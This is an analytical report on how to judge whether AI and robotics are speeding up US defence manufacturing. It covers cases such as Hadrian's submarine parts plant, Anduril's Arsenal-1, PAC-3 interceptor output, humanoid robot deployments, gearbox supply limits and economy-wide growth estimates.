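Hadrian, a US manufacturer that runs its factories with its own AI software, opened a plant in Cherokee, Alabama, on March 20, 2026, to make components for the Navy's Virginia-class and Columbia-class submarines. Robots are meant to do welding, fabrication and assembly. According to SlashGear's *US Navy Set To Open 2.2M Square Foot AI-Powered Defense Facility*, the plan is to produce the first parts within one year, reach full production about a year later and automate roughly 80% of the work. The next section explains how to check automation percentages like this one.

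Other accounts measure the ramp from different starting points. Hadrian (2026) expects the first phase to reach full-rate capacity within 24 months of contract award, which presumably came before the opening. Baird Maritime's *Newly opened facility Alabama facility to manufacture submarine components* reports an estimate of 18 to 24 months from "initiation" to set up the automated lines, qualify the components, comply with the submarine safety programme and start low-rate production. Counting from the opening gives Hadrian the latest deadlines, March 2027 for first parts and March 2028 for full production.

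*Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant* (Everett, 2026) reports that the company opened its first round of hiring for the plant in September 2026, almost six months after the ceremony. The first openings were for senior managers and engineers, and Hadrian was still building out a $360 million production facility on the site. It wants more than 100 employees by the end of 2026 and 900 by the end of 2029. On this schedule, hiring would continue for 21 months after the planned date for full production. This may be because the full-rate promise covers only the first phase, but an observer would need to know how many parts a month "full rate" means.

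Hadrian avoided much of the building work by moving into a railcar factory that had closed in 2021. The best comparison is therefore converting a car plant, which takes six to ten months, plus the time needed to qualify submarine parts. Producing the first parts after a year would be a respectable pace, but it would not show that AI had made the ramp unusually fast.

Hadrian's more unusual claim is that its software automates the most difficult steps, so technicians with little manufacturing experience can become fully productive within 30 days, in an industry where training has taken years. If that is true, the plant could add shifts much faster than its competitors. An observer could test the claim by comparing accepted parts per labour hour between technicians in their second month and experienced ones.

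### Anduril's Arsenal-1

Anduril announced its Arsenal-1 factory near Columbus, Ohio, in January 2025 and planned to begin manufacturing there in July 2026. It began early, in March 2026, with the Fury, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. The first Ohio-built Fury came off the line 557 days after the announcement, on July 27, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. That is about eighteen months, which is quick by Denain and Rivière's standard for Western countries.

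At that point, the main building was unfinished and a second building was still a shell, according to WVXU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). Anduril doesn't expect to finish the whole campus until 2035. The Fury line can make up to 150 aircraft a year in its current form, and its manager said three shifts could build up to 12 a month, as reported in WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026).

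Hiring, which is only a leading indicator, is ahead of plan. The plant had about 140 workers in July and more than 300 by October 19, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). Anduril had expected roughly 250 by the end of the year.

Causes other than AI could explain much of the speed. A county commissioner said the county had spent 20 years preparing sites for manufacturers. Ohio's development agency gave a $310 million grant. Anduril also designed the Fury to be easy to make. *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (Stone, 2026) reports that the company chose aluminium over titanium, borrowed composite techniques from makers of recreational boats and picked a business-jet engine with an established supply chain.

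Anduril had also been building the aircraft at a low rate in California and declines to say how many it made, according to FlightGlobal's *Anduril begins production of YFQ-44A autonomous fighter at new Ohio factory*. The missing count matters because Wright's law predicts the hours per aircraft from the total number built. Suppose Anduril had already built 20, the first had taken 1,000 hours and the learning rate was 20%. If all the experience carried over, the first Ohio aircraft would be the 21st and take about 375 hours. An observer who thought it was the first ever built would credit the new factory with a saving of more than 60% that came from earlier production in California.

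Orders may limit Fury production before factory capacity does. In March, FlightGlobal reported that the winner of the Air Force competition would receive orders for at least 100 aircraft, and in June the service chose Anduril's aircraft for production. At 12 a month, Arsenal-1 could build 100 in less than nine months. Without further orders, Anduril would have little reason to keep the line at full rate.

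Anduril expected to be making its Roadrunner interceptor, Barracuda cruise missiles and a classified system at its Arsenal-1 factory by the end of 2026. Under a framework agreement it signed in May 2026, the company is due to deliver the first 1,000 ground-launched Barracudas in 2027, according to *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By contrast, the Tomahawk cruise missiles in the fiscal 2027 budget request will begin to arrive in March 2030, after a production lead time of 34 months, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. AI is only one possible reason for the difference, because the Barracuda is a much simpler missile and was already flying before the agreement.

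### The PAC-3 MSE interceptor

The PAC-3 MSE is an interceptor that Patriot batteries fire at incoming missiles. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 in 2025, over 20% more than in 2024. In January 2026 it signed a seven-year framework agreement with the Pentagon to raise annual capacity from about 600 to 2,000, which CSIS says is due by 2030.

Meeting the target would continue Lockheed Martin's earlier growth trend. Going from 620 a year to 2,000 in five years takes growth of about 26% a year. The company had already raised production by more than 60% over the previous two years, which is also about 26% a year. Sustaining that rate gets harder as the yearly increases get larger.

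By October 2026 Lockheed Martin was making about 80 interceptors a month, according to its chief operating officer, Frank St. John. The figure appears in *„Lockheed Martin“ ја зголемува годишната прогноза поради силната побарувачка за ракети*, a Macedonian report from Denar.mk that relays Bloomberg. Eighty a month is 960 a year, 55% more than in 2025. The growth factor has therefore risen from about 1.2 to 1.55, a ratio of 1.3, which is slightly below Epoch AI's range for demand shocks without advanced AI. The comparison is rough because it sets a recent monthly rate against a full-year total. Still, the company would have had to deliver more than about 1,640 interceptors in 2026 to exceed the top of the range.

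In December, Lockheed Martin's chief financial officer, Evan Scott, said the year's deliveries had exceeded the ramp goals in the multiyear arrangements, according to MarketBeat's *Lockheed Martin Targets $500 Billion Backlog as Missile Production Ramps Up*. Outsiders would need both the goals and the delivery counts to tell how large the margin was.

Suppliers may now determine how fast production can grow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) puts the production lead time at 24 months for the missile and 30 for its solid rocket motor. It attributes these times to slow curing and to the years it takes to qualify a new supplier. L3Harris's Aerojet Rocketdyne makes the motor, along with motors for the Tomahawk and several other missiles, so the programmes may have to compete for its capacity.

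Boeing makes every seeker, the radar that guides the missile to its target, at one plant in Huntsville, Alabama. It delivered about 650 to 700 in 2025, but building 80 missiles a month would take 960 seekers a year. Either Boeing has raised its output or Lockheed Martin is drawing on a stock of seekers, which can't last. In April 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement to triple seeker production. That would bring it to 1,950 to 2,100 a year, barely enough for the 2030 target.

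With a lead time of 24 months, most interceptors delivered in autumn 2026 probably come from orders placed in 2024 or earlier. AI tools that Lockheed Martin installed in 2026 could speed up final assembly immediately, but any effect on newly ordered motors wouldn't reach deliveries until 2028 or later. FPRI expects the interceptors funded by an emergency contract in April 2026 to arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, was somewhat more hopeful about missile makers in general. He told Congress in April 2026 that they would need one to two years to scale (quoted in Fox News, *Vance pushes back on report of stockpile concerns*).

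Funding is a separate obstacle. As with FAMM, the framework agreement was not a contract. Several analysts stress this limit of such deals in Defense One's *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (2026). In July the Pentagon followed the agreement with a PAC-3 MSE contract worth up to $58.6 billion, which lets work begin before the two sides settle the price. But according to CSIS, 92% of the interceptors in the fiscal 2027 budget request depended on a separate spending bill whose passage was uncertain in August.

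Capital spending gives an early sign of whether companies are preparing for higher production rates. CSIS found that listed companies with framework agreements spent 31% more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports a smaller rise of about 7%, from $1.19 billion to $1.27 billion over the first nine months of the year. Its figure also covers aircraft and other businesses, so missile plants may have received a larger increase.

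A cheaper version, the PAC-3 ACE, may be a better test of AI's effect on the whole path from design to production. Lockheed Martin modified both ends of the missile and removed the small motors that steer it in the last moments, so it explodes near its target instead of hitting it. Defense One puts the first flight in early 2028 and the start of production 18 months later, around mid-2029. Much of the missile already exists, so if AI greatly speeds up design and testing, the company should beat those dates. But the PAC-3 ACE still had no contract in August 2026.

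### X-Bow's rocket motors

X-Bow Systems makes solid rocket motors, one of the parts in shortest supply. In October 2025 it agreed to install an AI platform from Astris AI, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, in its production facilities. *AI integration to boost X-Bow's solid rocket motor production* (Taylor, 2025) lists the aims as real-time process control, secure analysis of technical data and higher throughput, but gives no output figures.

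A useful comparison would cover production of the same motor before and after the installation. X-Bow would have to report accepted motors per month for each mixer and oven, and the share it rejects. If each oven yielded more good motors a month at the same cure time, better process control would be a likely cause. In the earlier example, where 80% of motors pass, eliminating rejects would raise output by a quarter. A larger gain per oven would require faster curing, fuller loads or less idle time between batches.

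### Dates and tests for each case

Meeting a deadline would show that a plan was realistic, but showing that AI made a difference requires a comparison with similar work done without it. The dates for Hadrian are counted from the plant's opening. The other dates are suggested checkpoints, with the Fury's full rate set for one year after the first Ohio aircraft and X-Bow's date set for two years after the AI agreement.

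| Case | Date | On schedule if | Evidence of an AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadrian, first parts | March 2027 | the buyer accepts components made in Cherokee | qualification takes much less time than for similar parts from a conventional plant |
| Hadrian, full production | March 2028 | the first phase holds its planned output for three months | new technicians match experienced ones within 30 days, at the same pass rate |
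| Arsenal-1, other products | end of 2026 | Roadrunner, Barracuda and the classified system are in production | none from this date alone |
| Arsenal-1, Fury at full rate | July 2027 | the Air Force accepts 12 aircraft a month for three months | hours per aircraft fall faster than on the California line, counting all units built |
| Ground-launched Barracuda | end of 2027 | Anduril has delivered 1,000 | hours per missile fall faster with each doubling than for similar missiles |
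| PAC-3 MSE | end of 2030 | deliveries reach 2,000 a year | lead times fall well below 24 and 30 months without new plant or larger stocks of parts |
| PAC-3 ACE | mid-2029 | production begins | production begins much earlier, after the same tests |
| X-Bow | October 2027 | no public output target to check | each oven yields more accepted motors a month than before the AI |

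## How much factory work robots do

If Hadrian automates roughly 80% of the work at its submarine plant, the labour it saves will depend on what the company is counting as work. A factory can automate most of its operations and still need most of its workers if the remaining operations, such as fitting cables or tracing faults, are slow.

### Hours of work, not numbers of operations

Robotic task coverage is the share of production work, weighted by labour hours, that machines complete at production speed without human help. Suppose building a missile takes ten operations and 100 hours of labour, and robots take over eight operations that accounted for 40 of those hours. Coverage is 80% by number of operations but 40% by hours. Each missile still needs 60 hours of human labour, so the same workforce can build at most 1.67 times as many (100/60). If Hadrian's 80% refers to hours, its output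 per worker could rise fivefold.

Both limits assume the robots need no supervision and that workers can move to the remaining operations. If people spend six minutes supervising for every hour of work the robots take over, each missile in the example takes 64 hours of labour and the gain falls to 1.56.

Other common figures measure coverage poorly. The number of robots installed includes machines that stand idle or replace older robots. The number of robots per worker goes up when a company lays people off, even if the robots do the same work as before. A car plant can have hundreds of robot arms welding bodies while people do most of the final assembly by hand.

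In October 2026 the Chinese humanoid robot maker AGIBOT proposed a closer measure of how much factory work robots do. According to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, the measure multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that run for 20 hours a day at 40% of a person's speed would do 80 hours of human work a day. In a plant whose daily production takes 200 hours of labour, they would cover 40% of the work. This holds only if the benchmark is an experienced worker, and a manufacturer could improve its score by choosing an easier benchmark.

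### Speed, interventions and set-up time

Five other measures help to show how useful the covered work is.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed against a person | an experienced worker's time per unit, divided by the robot's | how many robots a given output requires |
| Intervention rate | corrections and restarts per hour or per task | how many robots one person can look after |
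| Scrap rate | share of units that fail inspection and go to waste | how many scarce parts the robots use up |
| Unattended hours | time between visits by a person, including visits to load parts | whether the plant can run at night |
| Set-up time | time from a new product's release to accepted output at full speed | how soon robots help after a factory changes product |

Small differences in reliability have a large effect on how many robots one worker can look after. A robot that succeeds in 98% of its attempts fails once in 50. If each attempt takes 40 seconds, it fails about every 33 minutes. A worker who needs three minutes to fix each failure could look after at most 11 such robots. At a success rate of 99.8%, the same worker could look after 110.

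*Habilis-β* (2026) describes a practical way to count interventions. The robot repeats a task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and testers record an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. An hour is short for a factory. A robot that averages one failure every eight hours would complete an hour-long test without failing almost nine times in ten.

Set-up time matters most for a military buildup, because many of the factories involved would be switching from other products. A car plant's robots can't do any of the work on a missile until engineers have fitted new grippers, reprogrammed the movements and shown that the parts pass inspection.

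Long set-up times also discourage automation. Suppose engineers need 400 hours to set up a robot for one operation, and the robot then saves two hours of labour on each missile. The plant has to build 200 missiles to recover the set-up time, which takes 20 months at ten missiles a month. A manager who expects the design to change sooner will leave the job to people. If AI cut the set-up to 20 hours, the plant would do so after ten missiles, and automation would make sense for many more operations. Redesigns would also stop production for less time. A line that stops for three weeks every quarter to adapt its robots loses almost a quarter of its production time.

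### A motor line that ran for five hours

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two robot arms on a working electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea. The test produced some of the best data on these measures, but the results are not independent because Kim, Nguyen and their colleagues all work for Neuromeka, which owns the factory.

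People still inserted and soldered three power cables on each motor, although machines already did the rest of the work on the production line. The cables bend unpredictably, and the gap between a cable's tip and its hole is at most 0.6 millimetres. Neuromeka's system kept conventional programming for the predictable movements and used learned controllers for the difficult ones. It made 108 motors in a run of five hours and ten minutes.

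The robot took an average of 159 seconds per motor, excluding pauses while people loaded parts, compared with 141 for experienced workers. With those pauses included, it averaged 172 seconds over the run of 108 motors. The workers average 169 seconds when their ten-minute break every hour is included, so over a shift the two are about equally fast.

Two of the 324 soldering operations failed, a success rate of 99.4%. The paper's summary presents this as the pass rate for finished products, but each motor has three joints. If the failures were on different motors, 98.1% of the motors were good.

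The test also gives a real example of coverage. An operator used to spend 319 seconds on each motor: 73 running a dipping machine, 163 soldering and moving between tasks, and 84 checking the result. The robots took over the second of these three activities, so coverage is 33% by count and 51% by hours. The count understates the benefit here. Output per worker could roughly double if the robots kept up, but they take 172 seconds per motor, which limits output to 1.85 times its earlier level.

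The system could not have run overnight, because someone had to load or remove parts every 12 to 15 minutes. An automatic cable feeder would help. Set-up looks more promising because engineers recorded less than 20 minutes of training data for each task, but the full set-up took far longer, since they also had to build the workstation, teach the fixed movements and prove the quality.

### Humanoids in factories

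Humanoid robots attract more attention because they might fit into plants designed for people, without a costly rebuild. Much of the evidence about them comes from demonstrations, which show that a robot can do a task at least once under chosen conditions. Evidence of sustained work would have to cover months of normal production and count the failures.

The US company Figure has published one of the longer records. Its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time in an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), two robots took part. They picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, and a conventional robot arm did the welding.

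The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 30,000 cycles of three parts each. They averaged 150 seconds per cycle, while BMW's line required 84. This average doesn't show whether the robots could meet the requirement, because they may have spent much of their time waiting for the line. Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no interventions per shift, but its account doesn't include the results. Figure does report that the forearm was the part that failed most often.

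Early publicity greatly exaggerated the work robots were doing. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of its robots was already working for BMW. Fortune (2025) found that until some time in March, a single robot had practised at the plant outside production hours. A real deployment followed, but dating it from Adcock's statement would place it months too early.

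BMW has since chosen a more varied job for the next model, Figure 03. All About Industries reports that the robot will take unsorted parts from containers and arrange them on a cart in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW describes humanoids as an addition to its existing automation.

In China, about 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports around 1,000 hours of running time in a year, more than 60,000 parts and a success rate above 98%. Each loading cycle takes 35 to 40 seconds, while a skilled worker needs about 15. At 15 seconds each, one person could have loaded 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of full-time work. If the 1,000 hours are the group's total, each robot averaged only about 67 hours. The robots can work in an oily, crowded workshop, but they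 have barely changed how much labour the plant needs.

*Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026), an article researched with AI, reports that the robots spent the shift sorting parts. It gives a success rate of 98% in July 2026, up from 90.2% in March. If these figures are accurate, the failure rate fell by four-fifths in four months. A single shift is still a demonstration, and months of production would be better evidence.

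Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that carmakers rarely publish comparisons between humanoids and people, and that a different part or an unexpected position can slow a humanoid down or stop it. Renault has the most ambitious plan in the Czech article, with ten humanoids in use by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later. Renault already runs 11,000 conventional robots and considers human dexterity irreplaceable, so whether it reaches 350 will be a good test of how useful the first ten are.

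The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require a remote human operator. Remote operation may protect workers or let them work from elsewhere, but it doesn't count towards coverage. Simpler machines are far more common in warehouses and other transport work. Suppliers sold about 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025.

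### General-purpose models on unfamiliar tasks

A general-purpose robot model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If one model could handle any reasonable instruction, robots would take much less time to set up. Researchers test for this ability by changing the objects, positions or surroundings.

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a 45% success rate for its own model over 30 tabletop tasks on real robots, compared with 37% for a rival called DM0. *X2Real* (2026) uses simulated tasks, on which its own model scores 53.9% under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. Another model, DreamZero, gets a fair way through many of the tasks but completes fewer than 5% of them, even under familiar conditions. Such partial progress encourages researchers, but it isn't enough for a factory, which can't ship partly fitted parts.

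Success also varies widely between tasks. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) compares robot programs before and after they were improved, using simulated layouts that the developers had kept hidden. The success rate rose from 9% to 82% for fastening screws, but only from 0% to 18% for inserting a key and from 2% to 7% for packing objects into a box. The first result is good news because assembly lines use a lot of screws, although almost one attempt in five still fails.

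In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. They conclude that existing models are not robust outside controlled conditions. The causes they list include imprecise positioning and a poor understanding of how a task unfolds over time.

None of these percentages measures coverage. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such benchmarks concentrate on unfamiliar conditions and leave out repeatability, speed and safety. The percentages may also understate what a model could do in a well-organised plant. According to the same paper, models are usually more sensitive to camera angles and starting positions than to lighting or background. A factory can bolt the camera down and hold each part in a fixture, but it has to make a new fixture for each product, which adds to the set-up time.

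The Kuavo robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the bearing parts steadily. City News Service reports that simulated data could raise a model's score only to between 30 and 60, and data from training grounds could raise it to about 80. The success rate passed 98% only with data from the production line. The most useful test for a buildup would be to give a robot a part it had never handled and record how long it took to reach a 99% success rate at full speed. If that time fell from months to days, it would be a strong early signal that factories could switch to making weapons quickly.

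### Robots in use and robots on sale

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. The total in use grew by only about 410,000, so roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced retired ones.

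China installed 354,000 robots, 59% of the world total, and the United States installed about 38,500. At those rates, China adds as many robots in about six weeks as the United States does in a year. China therefore has more robots to redirect in a buildup, although how quickly it could redirect them depends on how long they take to set up.

The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which requires growth of about 7% a year from its 2026 forecast. Its forecast is a reasonable baseline for the next few years. If installations ran far ahead of it, an observer would have to find out whether the cause was better AI, cheaper machines or government subsidies.

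Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster than production of robotic arms, but from a much smaller base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They put output of robotic arms at about 570,000, doubling roughly every eight years. They consider the humanoid trend an anomaly, because growth is easier from a few thousand units than from half a million, and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

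Other counts of humanoids differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics reports about 7,000 sales in 2025, but it counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use. City News Service gives 18,000 shipments for China alone and expects 62,500 in 2026. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled in 2026, equivalent to doubling every six months, and that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

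Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, likewise says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that research institutions and companies collecting data for AI models bought many of the humanoid robots sold in 2025. Carmakers were running trials with at most a few dozen robots in a plant.

Even in full use, the humanoids would not have done much work. If all 16,000 had worked 20 hours a day at 40% of human speed, they would have done the work of 16,000 people on eight-hour shifts. A few large factories employ that many.

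### The limit set by gears

If demand for humanoids surged, precision reducers would probably run short first. A reducer is a gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one that can move a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's parts list, six are planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each type's annual output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids.

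That is a theoretical maximum, because other machines use the same gears. It is also about five doublings above 2025 output. If output kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would reach the limit around mid-2028, unless suppliers had expanded by then. Manufacturers would reach it sooner if their robots had more dexterous hands, because each robot could then need three or more times as many reducers.

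Suppliers can expand, since making reducers requires micrometre tolerances but no clean rooms, and Chinese companies are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges. If the surge began at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Part of the delay would come from building new factories, even at China's fast construction speeds.

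Orders for reducers and for the machine tools that cut them should rise before humanoid deliveries do, which makes them an early indicator. Higher prices and longer waits for reducers would suggest that their supply had started to limit humanoid production. The projections are for an expansion run by ordinary managers and engineers, so if reducer output grew much faster than projected, that could be a sign that AI was helping.

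### How fast robots could multiply

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build more robots. Forethought estimates that once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, the number of robots might initially double in about a year. The estimate covers every kind of machine that does physical work and assumes today's physical technology, cheap and abundant AI labour, and full automation of physical work.

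One of Forethought's two calculations starts from the value US factories added in 2022, which was about 48% of the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could make this two to four times faster. Adjusting for human labour, which is about half of the cost, lengthens the doubling time, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than offset this. The resulting doubling time is a year or less.

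The other calculation, to which Forethought gives less weight, estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done in each, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought then lengthens this to between one and two years, because growth on that scale would require new factories, and building them quickly costs more. Replacing human planners and engineers with AI might halve the cost of a robot, reducing the payback time to about a year.

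Forethought's main text gives a doubling time of around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years", so the estimate is less precise than the main text suggests.

The payback calculation can be repeated with observed figures. Kuavo works at about 40% of a skilled person's speed. If it ran three times as many hours, it would do the work of 1.2 people, worth $48,000 a year, and would take about 25 months to earn $100,000, before any spending on repairs or supervision. The result depends heavily on speed and running hours, which robot makers could publish now. It doesn't refute Forethought's estimate, which concerns much better robots.

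The calculation from factory output has a different weakness. American factories also make food, medicines and clothes, and a bakery can't switch to making machine tools. Robot factories depend on mines and power stations, which would need more equipment too. Binder's calculation deals with this problem more directly because it traces what industries buy from one another.

The size of the existing stock is another obstacle. Doubling the stock of 5 million industrial robots in a year would mean installing another 5 million, over eight times as many as in 2025. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could make output of mature types such as robotic arms double every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, manufacturers would need two and a half to four years to reach 5 million a year. The stock would also grow during that time, so the first one-year doubling would come even later, unless AI made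 output grow faster.

Forethought's estimate is conditional, so slow growth today is weak evidence against it. The estimate would gain support if ordinary manufacturers, without subsidies, found that robots paid for themselves within a year and ordered more, or if labour hours per robot fell steeply in the factories that make robots and reducers. It would look badly wrong if robots matched people in speed and reliability on unfamiliar work but their numbers still took five years to double. The likely causes of that slow growth would be gears, machine tools or construction.

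UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou, China, could provide early evidence. It opened on September 12, 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, or about one every ten minutes. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) reports that UBTECH's own robots do some of the production work alongside people, but that the company has not disclosed how much. If UBTECH published the labour hours per robot each quarter, and the share of those hours its own robots had taken over, outsiders could see whether robots were starting to speed up the production of robots.

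## Backlogs, spare capacity and economy-wide measures

Factory records can show whether robots save labour in one plant. But a weapons buildup draws on thousands of plants, and the one that holds back the rest may be a small casting or chemicals supplier that publishes nothing. National statistics on orders, prices and capacity use include such suppliers, though grouped with many other firms.

### Four signs of a full plant

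Unfilled orders are those that manufacturers have accepted but not yet shipped. Dividing them by monthly shipments gives the backlog in months, which by Little's law is roughly the average wait. A supplier's lead time is the wait it quotes to a new customer. Input prices show how hard buyers are competing for materials and parts. Capacity use is a plant's output as a share of the most it could make.

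Suppose AI speeds up missile design, and the air force orders twice as many rocket motors from a supplier whose ovens are already full. The backlog, lead time and price all rise, while shipments barely change. If AI instead helps the supplier make more good motors in the same ovens, shipments rise, the lead time falls, and the supplier has less reason to raise its price. In general, stronger demand raises both price and output, while better supply raises output and lowers price.

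In a real buildup, demand and supply would probably rise together, and the price might hardly change. New ovens would shorten the lead time even without AI, so an observer also has to track investment in plant and equipment.

### US defence orders in 2026

US manufacturers' new orders for defence capital goods were 58.5% higher in July 2026 than in July 2025, and 43.3% higher over the year to date, according to Modern Distribution Management's *U.S. Durable Goods Orders Rise 1.1% in July, Core Flat* (2026). The category covers weapons and ordnance, missiles and spacecraft, military aircraft and ships, and communications and navigation equipment.

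The backlog has grown much more slowly. It rose about 10%, from $205.4 billion in June 2025 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Durable Goods Orders June 2025*, 2025) to $225.3 billion in June 2026, and reached $229.5 billion in September (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *Manufacturers' Unfilled Orders*, 2026). The monthly increase shrank from $3.8 billion in June to $0.5 billion in September. A backlog grows when new orders exceed shipments, so by September the two were nearly equal.

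The defence backlog shortened slightly in the spring when measured in months of shipments. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) reported unfilled defence orders of $210.2 billion in February and shipments of $17.3 billion, which works out to 12.2 months. It reported that by May the backlog had risen by 5.2% to $221.2 billion and shipments by 7.5% to $18.6 billion, which works out to 11.9 months. These figures therefore don't show a lengthening wait across the industry as a whole.

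This is weak evidence that AI has relieved a constraint. It covers three months, and the figures are in dollars, so higher prices can look like higher output. Missile makers were also investing more in plant, and that investment, like overtime, can raise output without AI.

An average of 12 months can also hide much longer waits, such as the 30 months for the PAC-3 MSE's rocket motor. If a scarce part accounts for 1% of the backlog by value, doubling the queue for it raises the total by only 1%, even if no missile can be finished without it. A long backlog also doesn't necessarily mean a shortage, because governments often order years ahead. Across all US manufacturing, the backlog was about 2.4 months of shipments in May 2025. It was the same in June 2026, based on figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Durable Goods Orders July 2026* (2026).

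Prices and lead times for machinery are also harder to interpret because AI companies are buying equipment too. Bernard Yaros, an economist at Oxford Economics, linked strong business orders to both "the AI buildout and a global defense buildup", in RTTNews' *U.S. Durable Goods Orders Jump 1.8% In September, More Than Expected* (2026). Data centres and missile plants both need electrical equipment, electronics and construction workers. AI could therefore make weapons plants slower and more expensive to build for a while, before it helps any of them produce more.

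### How much more existing plants could make

The Census Bureau's Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity measures spare capacity in manufacturing. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on automated growth, describes how the survey compares a plant's actual output with two higher levels. Full production is what the plant could sustain in normal market conditions without extending its hours. Emergency production is the most it could make with no limits on hours or scheduling, allowing for realistic maintenance. The survey also reports how many hours a week plants run.

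Suppose a motor plant makes 60 motors a month, could make 80 with its present shifts, and could make 110 by running day and night. It is using 75% of its full production capability and 55% of its emergency capability. A large order could raise output from 60 to 80 without AI. If AI improved the plant itself, the figures of 80 and 110 should rise even without new equipment. Capability is therefore a better indicator of AI's effect than the rate of use, which rises with any surge in orders.

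Neither benchmark includes the time a plant would need to reach it. Spare capacity of 50 motors a month is of little use in an emergency if the company needs two years to hire and train a night shift. An observer would also want each plant to estimate how many months the increase would take and what the plant would run short of first. Adding up the plants' estimates can mislead, because each plant might count on hiring the same workers or buying the same propellant.

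### How fast an automated economy could grow

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses these survey figures to calculate Binder's forecast of yearly doubling. The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used them to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners adopted the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

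The idea is easiest to follow in an economy that makes only one good, a general-purpose machine. Let a be the share of output that production uses up as materials, d the share that replaces worn-out machines, and b the value of the machines needed for each dollar of annual output. If nobody consumes anything, everything left over becomes new machines, and output grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) / b

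If a is 0.45, d is 0.05 and b is 0.80, then g is 0.625 a year and output doubles about every 1.1 years (ln 2 / g).

The full calculation does the same for 398 US industries at once, using tables for 2017. It finds the von Neumann growth rate, which is the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together, in the right mix, while supplying what the others need. With free labour and plants used as they are today, this rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

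The calculation assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that the economy reinvests all its output, and that there is no foreign trade or technical progress beyond automation. The series then relaxes some of these assumptions one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times in years, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above.

| Assumption | Plants used as today | Emergency plant use |
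|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining needs more plant, and costlier energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes a month to enter service, and buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the growing output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots barely slow growth because the series assumes they are very good and cheap. A $30,000 body does the work of about four full-time employees, since it runs almost all the time. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, and nothing else changes, the doubling time at today's plant use is still only 2.1 years. Construction delays slow growth more, because in an economy that doubles every ten months, the resources tied up in a two-year building project could otherwise have more than doubled.

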